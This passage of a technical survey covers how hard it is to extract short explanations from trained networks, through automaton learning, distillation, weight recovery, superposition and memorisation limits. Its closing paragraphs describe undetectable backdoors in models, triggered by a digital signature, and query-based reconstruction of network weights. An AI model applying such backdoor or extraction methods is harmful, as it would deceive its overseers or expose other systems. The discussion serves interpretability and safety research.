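The first row is John Hopcroft's algorithm of 1971. It separates accepting states from the rest, then splits a group whenever some letter sends two of its members to different groups. Suppose an automaton counts a's modulo 4 and accepts when the count is 0 or 2. The first groups are {0, 2} and {1, 3}. The letter a sends each group into the other and b changes nothing, so no group splits and two states are enough. The method works because two states can merge exactly when the same continuations of the string lead to acceptance from both, so there is only one smallest automaton.

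Given only a list of labelled strings, one can build a tree-shaped automaton with a branch for each string, but finding the smallest automaton that fits the list is NP-hard. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth proved that it is NP-hard even to find one whose size is at most a fixed polynomial in the minimum (recounted in Michaliszyn and Otop, *Approximate Learning of Limit-Average Automata*, 2019). *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (2014) shows that even coming within a factor of N^(1−ε) of the minimum is NP-hard, where N is the total length of the list. The tree has about N states, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better result than the tree unless P = NP.

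The tree is an automaton that anyone can read, so shrinking a given automaton is also hard if the result only has to agree with it on a list of strings. Requiring exact equivalence instead makes the problem harder for circuits but easier for automata, where every string whose label doesn't matter adds another choice to the search.

Tolerating errors can make the problem easier or harder, depending on how many are allowed. If any finite number is acceptable, a fast algorithm finds the smallest automaton, and *Optimal Hyper-Minimization* (2011) gives an algorithm that finds one of that size with the fewest errors. But *On minimising automata with errors* (2011) proves that the problem becomes NP-complete when both the number of states and the number of errors are limited. The difficulty also depends on the type of automaton. *Stability and Complexity of Minimising Probabilistic Automata* (2014)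 shows that exact minimisation is NP-hard for automata that move between states at random.

The last row of the table is Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L*, which uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the target accepts a chosen string. An equivalence query tests a whole automaton and returns either "correct" or a string on which that automaton is wrong. L* records in its own table whether the target accepts each combination of a beginning and an ending. Two beginnings with different rows must lead to different states. Once this table defines an automaton, L* submits it in an equivalence query, and each wrong automaton reveals at least one more state. If the smallest automaton for the target has n states, L* needs at most n equivalence queries, and no automaton it submits has more than n states.

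If the extracted automaton only has to be faithful on a distribution, a batch of random strings drawn from that distribution can replace each equivalence query. This is consistent with Pitt and Warmuth's theorem, which applies when the learner has only a fixed list of labeled strings and can't make membership queries about others. L* needs a target that behaves like a small automaton on every string, including strings that never occur in the data.

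### Automata from recurrent networks

A trained network can be used to answer Angluin's queries. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) did this in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a vector of numbers after each item. A membership query takes one run of the network. Equivalence queries are harder because the vector can take an enormous number of values. Weiss and colleagues divide the space of vectors into a few regions and treat each region as a state, which gives a crude automaton to compare with the one proposed by L*. If the two disagree on a string, running the network on it shows which is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample for L*. Otherwise, the regions need to be divided more finely.

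The method extracted accurate automata even from networks with large state vectors. But when the proposed automaton agrees with the crude one, the network may still differ from both on some string, and no finite automaton matches a network that counts without limit. Large language models are unlikely to match a small automaton, since an automaton that can repeat any ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 needs about 10^47 states.

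### Distillation with access to the weights

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) gives a general definition, called PAC-distillation, of the task of replacing a complicated model with a simpler one. The algorithm receives a model f from a source class F, including its weights, and must output a model from a target class G that approximates f. The requirements are those of PAC learning, including the permitted error ε and failure probability δ, but a PAC learning algorithm receives only f's labels on random inputs.

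Distillation requires very little data when F and G are countable and every model in F has arbitrarily good approximations in G. In that case, log(1/δ)/ε samples are enough, up to a constant factor. For 1% error and 95% confidence, this expression is about 300, while the Occam bound for a 1,000-gate circuit required 1.2 million labelled examples. The theorem does not bound computing time, however. If F contains arbitrary lookup tables, the worst-case equivalence with proper learning still applies, so any saving in time has to come from a narrower F.

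A k-junta is a function that depends on only k of its d input bits. Theorists conjecture that learning one from noisy examples takes about d^k steps. Given a network that computes a k-junta, one can locate a relevant bit by finding two inputs with different outputs and running a binary search over the bits where they differ. The whole procedure needs about k log d + 2^k log(1/δ) runs of the network, up to a constant factor, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For 10 relevant bits out of 1,000, that is a few thousand runs, compared with the conjectured 10^30 steps for learning from noisy examples. The procedure does not use the network's weights and requires only that the network ignore most of its input.

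### Reading a decision tree from a network's activations

Boix-Adserà's main algorithm uses the network's internals. Suppose a network computes the same function as a decision tree with s nodes and depth r. Each node of the tree corresponds to the AND of the answers on the path to it. For example, a tree for x1 AND (x2 OR x3) that tests x1, then x2, then x3 has seven nodes, and the node that tests x3 corresponds to x1 AND NOT x2.

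The linear representation assumption requires that, for each of these ANDs, some weighted sum of the network's activations (the outputs of its internal neurons) equals 1 on every input where the AND is true and 0 on every input where it is false. The squares of the weights in each sum must add up to at most τ².

The algorithm searches for the ANDs one bit at a time, starting with the individual bits and their negations. For each candidate, it fits a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations within the size limit, to predict the candidate's value on random inputs. It discards candidates that no probe predicts well, extends each remaining candidate with each possible bit or negated bit, and repeats this up to depth r. The assumption guarantees that the algorithm keeps every AND in the true tree.

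Other ANDs may also survive, and with 100 input bits there are 2.4 billion ANDs of five bits or their negations. Boix-Adserà proves that at most 2^(3k+4) τ²B² ANDs of k bits can survive, where B is the greatest length of the activation vector, and the number of input bits does not appear in this bound. The bound holds because different ANDs are such different functions that activation vectors of limited length cannot make many of them readable with small weights.

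The second phase builds a tree from the ANDs kept in the first phase. For each AND, the algorithm estimates how often the network outputs 1 rather than 0 on inputs where that AND is true. A dynamic program then finds the tree of at most s nodes that agrees with the network most often, building the best subtrees from the leaves up. An older form of this method, which Raviv describes, finds the smallest decision tree for a function in time polynomial in the length of its truth table. If one-way functions exist, no method can find the smallest circuit for a function in time polynomial in that length.

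The running time is polynomial in d, s, 1/ε, τ, B, the number of activations and 2^r. When r is about log s, 2^r is polynomial in s. The fastest known algorithm that learns trees from random examples takes d^O(log s) steps and may return a tree with d^Ω(log s) nodes. Under the uniform distribution, the factor 2^r disappears because few inputs reach deep branches. But the advantage is smaller there, because an algorithm that only queries the network needs only about d² · s^O(log log s) steps for a fixed error.

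Boix-Adserà tested a practical version on networks trained to compute random decision trees on 100 bits. It kept the k best candidates at each depth instead of using a fixed error threshold. With k = 50, it recovered all five trees of depth 3 perfectly, using 1.4% of the probes that a search through every AND would need. For trees of depth 5, accuracy was between 69% and 81% with k = 10. With k = 1,000, accuracy was 100% on four of the five trees and 97% on the other, after about 540,000 probes, or 0.02% of an exhaustive search. So the assumption held well enough in networks trained to compute small trees.

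Koch and colleagues proved that finding the smallest decision tree is NP-hard, even with queries, using functions built from graphs. In the simplest version, the function takes one input bit for each point of a graph and outputs 1 exactly when the input marks the two ends of an edge and nothing else. The size of the smallest tree depends on the minimum number of points needed to touch every edge, which is NP-hard to compute. The function is easy to write down from the list of edges, but writing it down does not reveal a small tree. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the hardness result to learners that may return a tree larger than the smallest by any constant factor.

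Boix-Adserà's algorithm would be slow on these functions. When the input marks an edge, changing any single bit changes the output, so a tree has to test all n bits on that path, and 2^r is at least 2^n. The linear representation assumption is also strong here, because it requires the network to contain the steps of a small tree in readable form, and someone who built a network from the list of edges would not know those steps.

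For large networks, Boix-Adserà cites many studies in which linear probes found meaningful concepts in the activations of trained models. These studies support a much weaker claim than the theorem's assumption that every step of one particular tree can be read exactly on all inputs. Superposition makes exact readings less likely, since features with overlapping directions interfere with one another. There is also little reason to expect a large network's overall behaviour to match a small decision tree, and Boix-Adserà hopes to extend the method to languages richer than decision trees.

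Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, study distilling a network into an algorithm on a graph. Each of the graph's n points holds one bit and updates it for l rounds, using a decision tree of depth r that reads the neighbours' bits. Such an algorithm can become very large when written as a single tree, so Le and Weber keep the loop. They assume that, for each AND in the tree, the source network's activations linearly represent the result of running the algorithm with that AND as the update rule. The running time is polynomial in s^n and 2^(nlr), so the method is efficient only for graphs of fixed size, few rounds and shallow trees. With n = 6, l = 6 and r = 2, 2^(nlr) is 2^72.

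Their experiments support the assumption less than Boix-Adserà's did. At depth 2, the source network was perfectly accurate, but the probes, which were trained on squared error, had an average test error of 0.21. Always guessing the average of a feature that is 0 or 1 gives a squared error of at most 0.25. With a strict limit on the weights, the probes' error rose to 1.9, although a looser limit might have done better. A heuristic version of the full algorithm produced models that were between 63% and 91% accurate.

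### Recovering weights from queries

Theorems about model extraction, in which an outsider reconstructs a network by querying it, use different assumptions. A ReLU network's output is a piecewise linear function of its input. In a network with one hidden layer, the function bends exactly where some neuron's weighted sum crosses zero. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) finds these bends by binary search along a line. The change in slope at a bend gives the neuron's weights, except for their overall sign.

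Getting the sign inside a neuron's ReLU wrong doesn't prevent extraction, because the resulting error is linear. For example, if a network's output is 6(2 − x) for x below 2 and 0 above, the true neuron is 6 · ReLU(2 − x), but 6 · ReLU(x − 2) − 6(x − 2) is the same function. A single extra linear term can correct the errors from all the neurons together. Earlier methods had to try every combination of signs or assume that there were no more neurons than inputs.

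Extracting a network with one hidden layer of any width takes a number of queries roughly proportional to its number of weights. The network must be in general position, which rules out coincidences such as two bends in the same place. A tiny random change to the weights almost always removes such coincidences. With two hidden layers, extraction takes polynomial time if the first layer has no more neurons than there are inputs and the output of the second layer always responds to a small change in any first-layer neuron. The second condition usually holds if the second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. These methods cannot extend to all deep networks if the assumption behind Chen and colleagues' hardness theorem for queries is true.

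There are similar results for attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text. An attention head gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) recovers a single head exactly. With several heads, a query reveals only the sum of their outputs. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) separates the heads by submitting one altered token followed by m copies of another. Head h then contributes c_h r_h/(m + r_h) to the change in output, where c_h and r_h depend on the head and the chosen tokens. Measuring the total change for 2H values of m determines c_h and r_h for each of the H heads.

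When tokens are vectors of d numbers, the full procedure takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries for H heads. That is about 28 million for one attention layer of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 heads and tokens of 768 numbers. The procedure requires exact outputs and the ability to submit any vector as a token, whereas users of a language model can submit only tokens from its vocabulary. Kim and Kim also show that when two heads are nearly alike, a small error in the outputs can cause an arbitrarily large error in the recovered weights. Their extension to a whole transformer covers only one layer.

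Recovering a network's weights gives an outsider what interpretability researchers usually start with, not an explanation of the network. Kim and Kim's method simplifies the network slightly by merging heads that always attend to the same tokens and removing groups whose outputs cancel. Otherwise the result is about as large as the original, and the task of finding a short description remains.

### Language models with low logit rank

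Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, make no assumptions about architecture. They consider a table with a row for each possible beginning of a text and a column for each continuation followed by a candidate next token. Each entry is the model's logit for that token (its log probability up to a constant). The model has logit rank d if every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows. Such a model is equivalent to a machine that stores d numbers and multiplies them by a fixed matrix after each token.

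A polynomial-time algorithm can learn a good approximation of a model by querying its logits, if the model's table is close enough to one of rank d. Samples of text are not enough, because even models of rank 2 can encode noisy parity, a problem theorists believe is hard.

Golowich and colleagues tested the assumption on OLMo2-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters, using 4,000 beginnings and 4,000 continuations. The error of the best rank-d approximation fell roughly as d^(−0.1), so halving it requires multiplying the rank by about 1,000. This shows some structure in the model, but far less than the theorem requires, which is that the error fall as a large power of 1/d.

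The learned model would also not be a small explanation. A simplified version of the algorithm used a model of rank 4,000 to imitate TinyStories-8M, a network with about 8 million parameters, and generate readable sentences. The equivalent machine for a model of that rank has a matrix of 16 million numbers for each token in the vocabulary.

### Decompiling transformers into programs

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) try to turn a transformer's weights into a short program. They use a version of RASP, a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, such as selecting positions and averaging over them. They prove that a transformer with GPT-2's architecture can be translated into an exactly equivalent program in their version, assuming that a fixed linear operation can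 replace each layer normalisation, a step that rescales the network's internal vectors.

This program is a form of the network's trace, and its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. A separate step tries to shorten it, with no guarantee of success. The method learns which parts it can remove with little effect on the output, then tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with standard ones from a library. Huang and colleagues count the result as a success if it makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of test inputs.

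For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, pruning reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. The pruned program averages over all positions to get each character's frequency, then outputs the most frequent character. A one-layer network trained on the same task gave an equivalent program. Line counts can understate a program's size, however, because a single line may contain a matrix with an entry for every pair of characters.

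Decompilation worked only for networks that were trained on short strings and also worked on longer ones. Networks for eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks generalised in this way, and all eight could be decompiled. Those for the other three tasks did not generalise and could not be decompiled. Among formal languages, decompilation worked for nine of the 14 whose networks generalised and for none of the three whose networks did not. Huang and colleagues suggest that the networks that failed to generalise contain no short program. That would explain the results, but the pruning method cannot prove it and may have missed short programs that exist.

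Huang and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning made language models satisfy the assumption about layer normalisation with little loss of performance, though a program extracted afterwards would describe the fine-tuned model. They think a whole language model is unlikely to be equivalent to a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. They find short programs for individual tasks more plausible, since language models contain induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Their method recovered the same mechanism from a small network trained to copy strings.

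## How trained networks differ from the circuit classes in the theorems

Trained language models do not clearly belong to either the families of networks in the hardness proofs or the families for which extraction provably takes little computation. Their weights come from gradient descent, their architecture limits how they compute, and they store many facts from their training data. The table shows how each difference affects the length of an explanation and the computation needed to find it.

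| Difference | Length of the explanation | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent chooses the function | No general effect | Lower in one respect: training cannot find ciphers with secret keys |
| Fixed depth | Fewer steps in sequence, no limit on total size | No lower in the worst case |
| Written reasoning steps | Longer without loops, unchanged with them | Higher if the explanation must predict the answer without running the steps |
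| Superposition | Long if the features combine arbitrarily | Higher |
| Memorised facts | Longer | Roughly proportional to the number of facts |
| Bias towards simple functions | Shorter | Unknown |

### What gradient training cannot find

Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the average error on a batch of examples. For some functions with tiny circuits, it has no such direction to follow. The standard example is subset parity, where the label is 1 if an odd number of k secretly chosen bits, out of n input bits, are 1. If k is 50, a chain of 49 gates computes the function, with each gate outputting 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. For n = 100, Gaussian elimination recovers the subset from 110 random examples more than 99.9% of the time.

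Suppose a network is trained to compute the parity of a hidden subset of 50 of its 100 input bits, with labels of +1 and −1 and squared error as the loss. There are about 10^29 possible subsets. The adjustment to a weight depends on the hidden subset only through the average of the label multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that weight. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and no sensitivity can correlate strongly with many of them. If the sensitivity always lies between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the candidate parities add up to at most 1, so a typical correlation is at most about 3 × 10^−15.

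An average over m random examples fluctuates by about 1/√m, so this signal would stand out only in a batch of about 10^29 examples. Even then, rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic, at roughly one part in 10^7, would hide it.

Michael Kearns's 1993 statistical query model generalises the argument. A learner in this model asks for averages over the data instead of seeing individual examples, and gets answers accurate to within some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001, an answer of zero is acceptable for all but a million of the candidate subsets, so each query eliminates at most a million. Eliminating 10^29 takes about 10^23 queries. Training a network with a billion weights involves a billion queries per step, so it would still take 10^14 steps.

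The argument depends on the noise. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that gradient descent on single examples can imitate any polynomial-time learner, including Gaussian elimination, if it starts from a specially constructed network, though nobody trains networks that way. The argument is also weaker when k is small. There are only 161,700 ways to choose 3 bits from 100, and Boaz Barak and colleagues showed in 2022 that ordinary training learns such small parities in roughly n^O(k) steps.

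A network trained only on labelled random inputs will almost never compute a large secret parity. It also won't compute a pseudorandom function with a secret key, since no fast learner can. One source of hardness in the earlier theorems therefore doesn't apply to these networks. But the functions that training finds don't necessarily have short explanations, and training misses some functions that do, such as large secret parities.

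Richer training data can also overcome the obstacle. If each example includes the running parity after every relevant bit, the learner only has to combine two bits at a time. Noam Wies and colleagues proved in 2022 that gradient descent can then learn parity. Human-written text contains many worked steps of this kind.

Functions that training finds often have parts that it can learn in order. With bits written as +1 and −1, consider x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3. The first term correlates with a single bit, so training learns it quickly, and a network that already uses x1 gets a usable signal for learning x1x2. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz showed in 2022 that this kind of staircase structure is nearly the exact condition for efficient learning in a certain class of two-layer networks. An explainer who watched the training might be able to follow the same steps, which is one reason to consider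 learning the explanation during training.

A function can be easy to learn even when its smallest description is hard to find. For example, an OR of a few input bits is a special case of a weighted vote, and gradient methods can easily train a single unit to take weighted votes. The trained unit may spread its weight over hundreds of correlated bits. Finding the fewest bits whose OR fits the same examples is as hard as set cover. Gradient descent does not have to solve that problem because its objective does not reward using few bits.

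### Fixed depth and written reasoning

A transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel, through a fixed number of layers regardless of the input's length. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can simulate any such transformer if the number of digits in its arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If two complexity classes are different, as most theorists believe, such a transformer cannot evaluate arbitrarily long logical formulas in one pass.

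The limit on depth also limits how many steps an explanation needs in sequence, but it puts no useful bound on the explanation's total size. A pass through 100 layers needs only a few hundred successive steps, but each step can involve millions of operations. Limited depth does not make finding an explanation easier in the worst case either. The clique network of Adolfi and colleagues has four layers, and constant-depth threshold circuits can compute pseudorandom functions if standard lattice assumptions hold.

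Fixed depth can even make a faithful explanation longer. A finite automaton has a short description as a loop over the letters of a string. A transformer has too few layers to run the loop on a long string, so it needs a shortcut. Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers can simulate T steps of any finite automaton with about log T layers by combining the effects of many letters in parallel. The loop still explains the outputs correctly, but it fails tests of interventional faithfulness because the network's intermediate values describe whole blocks of letters and no variable in the loop corresponds to them.

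Language models overcome the depth limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that a constant-depth transformer that writes T tokens before answering can compute anything a Boolean circuit with T gates can. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve every problem in P.

Whether reasoning tokens lengthen an explanation of a model's answer depends on whether the explanation is a circuit or a program. A model with a billion parameters performs about two billion operations per token, so a circuit for an answer that follows 10,000 tokens of reasoning would have around 2 × 10^13 operations. A program with a loop would be no longer than it would be without the reasoning, because the same weights produce every token. But people might still have to run the program to predict the answer, since theorists believe that some problems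 in P have no substantial shortcut. The written steps already provide part of the explanation, but they leave out what the network computed between tokens.

### Computing with overlapping features

Superposition lets a network represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This works when only a few features are active at once, because they then interfere little with each other. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Computing new features from overlapping ones takes far more neurons than representing them.

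*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how to compute the AND of every pair among m features. The obvious method uses one neuron for each pair. In the paper's construction, each neuron instead adds up a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active whenever at least two features in its subset are active. To read off "A and B", one averages the neurons whose subsets contain both features.

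Suppose ten neurons contain both A and B, and one of them also contains F. When A and F are active but B is not, that neuron outputs 1 and the other nine output 0. The average is 0.1, close to the correct answer of 0. When only A and B are active, all ten neurons output 1.

If each of the m input features has its own coordinate, the number of neurons needed for error ε grows only as log⁸m/ε². If the inputs are in superposition, it grows roughly as √m/ε². These savings may require enormous networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that log⁸m is about 2.5 × 10^10 for a million features. With an error of 0.1, and taking the unstated constant to be 1, the first construction would need about 2.5 × 10^12 neurons, which is more than the obvious method of using one neuron for each of the roughly 5 × 10^11 pairs.

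Small errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues alternate between layers that compute and layers that reduce the errors. A network with d neurons per layer can then imitate a circuit with roughly d^1.5 gates per layer, on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. The survey describes the supporting argument as a proof sketch.

These constructions give upper bounds on the number of neurons needed. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a lower bound by counting. A network could output the ANDs of m′ different pairs in any of m′! orders. If one architecture can produce all of these orders by changing its parameters, some settings of the parameters must take at least log₂(m′!) bits to write down, which is about 18.5 million bits for a million ANDs. A bound of the same form, m′ log m′, holds even if the network may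 err on a constant fraction (below half) of the relevant inputs.

Adler and Shavit show that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features if the number of layers and the number of bits per parameter are constant. They also construct a network that nearly reaches this limit, computing m′ features with on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons for inputs with at most two active features.

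The lower bound is compatible with the construction by Hänni and colleagues, which computes the ANDs of all pairs of m features, about m²/2 in total, with only about √m neurons. The bound concerns networks that must be able to produce any list of ANDs. The construction produces one fixed list, every pair in the standard order, which takes no parameters to specify.

The same counting argument applies to explanations. An explanation that lists which ANDs a network computes, and in which order, must specify one of m′! possibilities, so for most lists it needs nearly 18.5 million bits when m′ is a million. Adler and Shavit's network takes on the order of m′ log² m′ bits to write down, so the best explanation can be shorter by a factor of at most about log m′, which is 20 for a million features if constants are ignored. But a network that computes all pairs can be explained in one sentence. How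 long an explanation must be therefore depends on how regular the connections between the features are, and superposition alone does not determine it.

Explanations are harder to find because each neuron takes part in many features, so searching over subsets of neurons examines the wrong units. The searcher must first identify the directions that represent features, and the survey reviews theorems showing that sparse autoencoders recover the true features only under strict conditions on sparsity. The searcher may also find computation that the network never uses. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable by some weighted sum of its neurons, so reading an AND from a network's activations with a probe does not show that later layers use it.

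Training can produce computation in superposition, at least in small networks. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, of which about two were active at a time. When trained on the usual squared error, the network computed half the ReLUs perfectly and ignored the other inputs. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well. Each input activated its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 inputs.

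Three numbers, together with a list of which neurons serve which input, describe the network well enough to bring the loss within 13% of the original. A solution without superposition has at least 26 times the original loss. The list takes about 2,400 bits, compared with 320,000 bits for the network's 10,000 weights at 32 bits each, so this explanation is more than a hundred times shorter than the network. An explanation that only had to match the network's outputs could be even shorter, because a regular list that a short program can generate worked about as well as the trained network's own. But that explanation would wrongly predict the effects of intervening on the trained network's neurons, because it would match them to the wrong inputs.

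It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites evidence from perturbation experiments that large language models correct errors in specific features, as the deep construction of Hänni and colleagues requires. This evidence is compatible with computation in superposition but doesn't show how regular the computation is.

### How many bits of facts a model holds

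Unlike behaviour that a much shorter rule can produce, a list of unrelated facts cannot be shortened. An explanation of everything a model has learned must therefore contain at least as many bits as the model has memorised. Several groups have measured how many bits a model can hold.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models on synthetic facts, such as a country and its capital, and found a limit of 2 bits per parameter. It estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained GPT-style models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much shorter the sequences could be encoded using the model. The average was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit arithmetic and 3.83 with 32-bit, so doubling the precision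 added less than 10%.

Later measurements are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers trained on random labels. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest model that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly. For sets of 1,560 facts or more, that model stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

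Suppose a model has memorised B bits of random data, which anyone can recover by querying the model. An explanation that gives the same answers lets them recover the same data. There are 2^B possible data sets but fewer than 2^(B−10) descriptions that are more than 10 bits shorter than B, so fewer than one data set in a thousand has such a short explanation. The explanation therefore almost always needs about B bits. If the data consists of 14-bit facts, allowing the explanation to get 1% of them wrong lowers this minimum by only about 2%.

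For a model with one billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each and filled to capacity, the measurements give these floors:

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Smallest explanation | Weights divided by explanation, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 98 megabytes | 20 |
| *Physics of Language Models* | 2 | 250 megabytes | 8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | 2.04–2.19 | 255–274 megabytes | 7–8 |
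| Morris and colleagues | 3.51 | 439 megabytes | 5 |

At one byte per character, 250 megabytes of text would fill 500 books of 500,000 characters each. If each fact contains 20 bits, 250 megabytes holds 100 million facts. So no complete explanation of such a model could be even a hundred times shorter than its weights.

Most of these figures come from models with far fewer than a billion parameters, and they measure capacity, which a model trained on ordinary text may not fill with facts. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on text memorise until they reach capacity, then memorise less about individual examples and rely more on general patterns. The floor for a real model is the number of unpredictable bits it holds, which nobody has measured for a large language model.

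Basareh and colleagues report that capacity grows exponentially with the width of the network, but this does not lower the minimum size of a network that stores a given set of facts. In their largest experiment, a network with only 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table memorised 49,920 facts, which contain about 700,000 bits. At 32 bits each, those parameters can hold at most 148,000 bits. The rest must be in the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each name and accounts for 99% of the network's parameters.

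Better training methods don't seem to make facts more compact. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on questions about facts ranging from well known to very obscure. If factual knowledge had improved as quickly as general benchmark performance, accuracy on these questions would have risen by 0.0129 a month at a fixed model size. Across 100 open-weight models with known release dates, it rose by 0.0013, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Li concludes that, unlike skills, facts do not compress. The test measures accuracy, so it supports the idea of a floor but doesn't measure it in bits.

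Memorised facts make an explanation long, but they are not necessarily hard to extract. Someone who knows which questions to ask can query the model for each fact, in time proportional to the number of facts. An explanation can be much shorter if it may refer to an encyclopedia, because it then has to record only which entries the model has memorised and what wrong answers it gives. If the 100 million facts were a random half of 200 million entries and the model gave no answer for the rest, this record would take 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes, instead of 250 megabytes. An explanation of a single skill can leave the facts out.

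### Evidence that training favours simple functions

Neural networks tend to compute simple functions even before training. In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues drew billions of random weight settings for a small network with seven binary inputs. Some functions appeared again and again, although there are 2^128 functions of seven bits and repeats would be very rare if all were equally likely. The repeated functions tended to have short descriptions according to a standard compression method. In 2025, Chris Mingard and colleagues reported that this bias towards simple functions is strong enough to cancel the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. They could also predict, from this bias and the data, which Boolean functions gradient descent would find.

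Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory relates this kind of preference to description length. A description of a trained network only has to give each weight to enough digits to keep the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) within some tolerance of its minimum. Suppose a weight w lies between −1 and 1, and its best value is 0. If the loss is w² and the tolerance is 10^−8, w has to be within 10^−4 of 0, which takes about 13 bits to specify. If the loss is w⁴, w only has to be within 10^−2 for the same tolerance, which takes about 7 bits.

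In general, the share of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so specifying one of them takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits. The exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, is 1/2 in the first example and 1/4 in the second. For a model in which every weight matters independently, λ is half the number of weights. In a neural network it can be far smaller, because many changes to the weights hardly affect the output.

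In 2025, Einar Urdshals and colleagues tested this connection on Pythia, a family of open language models. They compared estimates of each model's learning coefficient with how far the model could be compressed by methods such as rounding its weights. The two were closely correlated, and in some cases the relationship was linear, so the learning coefficient seems to measure something about how much information a trained network contains. But the compressed description is still a list of weights, and rounding those weights from 16 bits to 4 cuts it to a quarter of its length without making the network easier to understand.

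Basareh and colleagues found a more direct sign of simplicity. When some of the facts followed from others, for example because a relation such as "sibling of" holds in both directions, a smaller network could memorise the whole set. They found this only after an extensive search for good training settings. When they tuned only learning rate and batch size, structured facts needed networks as large as random facts did. So training can exploit regularities in data, but it does not do so reliably.

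All this makes it more likely that a trained network has an explanation much shorter than its weights, apart from the facts it has memorised. But the existence of a short explanation implies little about how much computation is needed to find it. A pseudorandom function with a known key also has a short description, and an obfuscated program may be equivalent to a much shorter one that no fast algorithm can recover. Training isn't designed to produce either of these, but it can favour simple functions without favouring weights that make their simplicity easy to see.

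### The assumption of Explanatory Optimism

Even a short explanation is useful only if people can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the assumption that people can. The principle covers intelligent systems that contain implicit explanations of the world and belong to a suitable "explanatory complexity class", a term they leave for others to define. The strong version holds that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of these systems, and the weak version holds that they can understand most of it.

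The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect a model's behaviour but cannot be translated into anything a person could understand. The strong version allows people plenty of time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability cannot succeed unless at least the weak version is true, but they offer no argument that it is. They also argue that researchers should consider changing direction if someone refutes it.

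Many interpretability researchers need this assumption, but it isn't enough for their purposes because it doesn't cover how much computation it takes to find the explanation. It also doesn't specify what counts as important. A person could understand any single fact in a list of 100 million, but nobody could read the whole list. If the facts count as important, the assumption may be true of a model that no individual will ever fully understand. If only the general mechanisms count, the minimum length set by memorised facts doesn't apply, and the explanation might be short enough to read.

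### Small circuits that call heuristic functions

Researchers may come to understand how the main parts of a model fit together without understanding the parts themselves. In a list of open research problems, *Computational Complexity Theory* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests formalising this by describing a model as a small circuit that calls heuristic functions. For example, a spam filter might compute "looks like an advertisement AND NOT (from a friend OR a reply)". The AND, OR and NOT explain how the filter combines its three judgements, but each judgement may come from a large network that nobody understands.

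AISI asks whether this assumption would change existing results on the hardness of detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a system behave differently. It thinks it might, because most encryption techniques need large circuits. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how to plant a backdoor whose trigger is a valid digital signature, so nobody without the secret key can find it by testing the model. A secure signature check needs thousands of gates, so it would not fit in a small top-level circuit.

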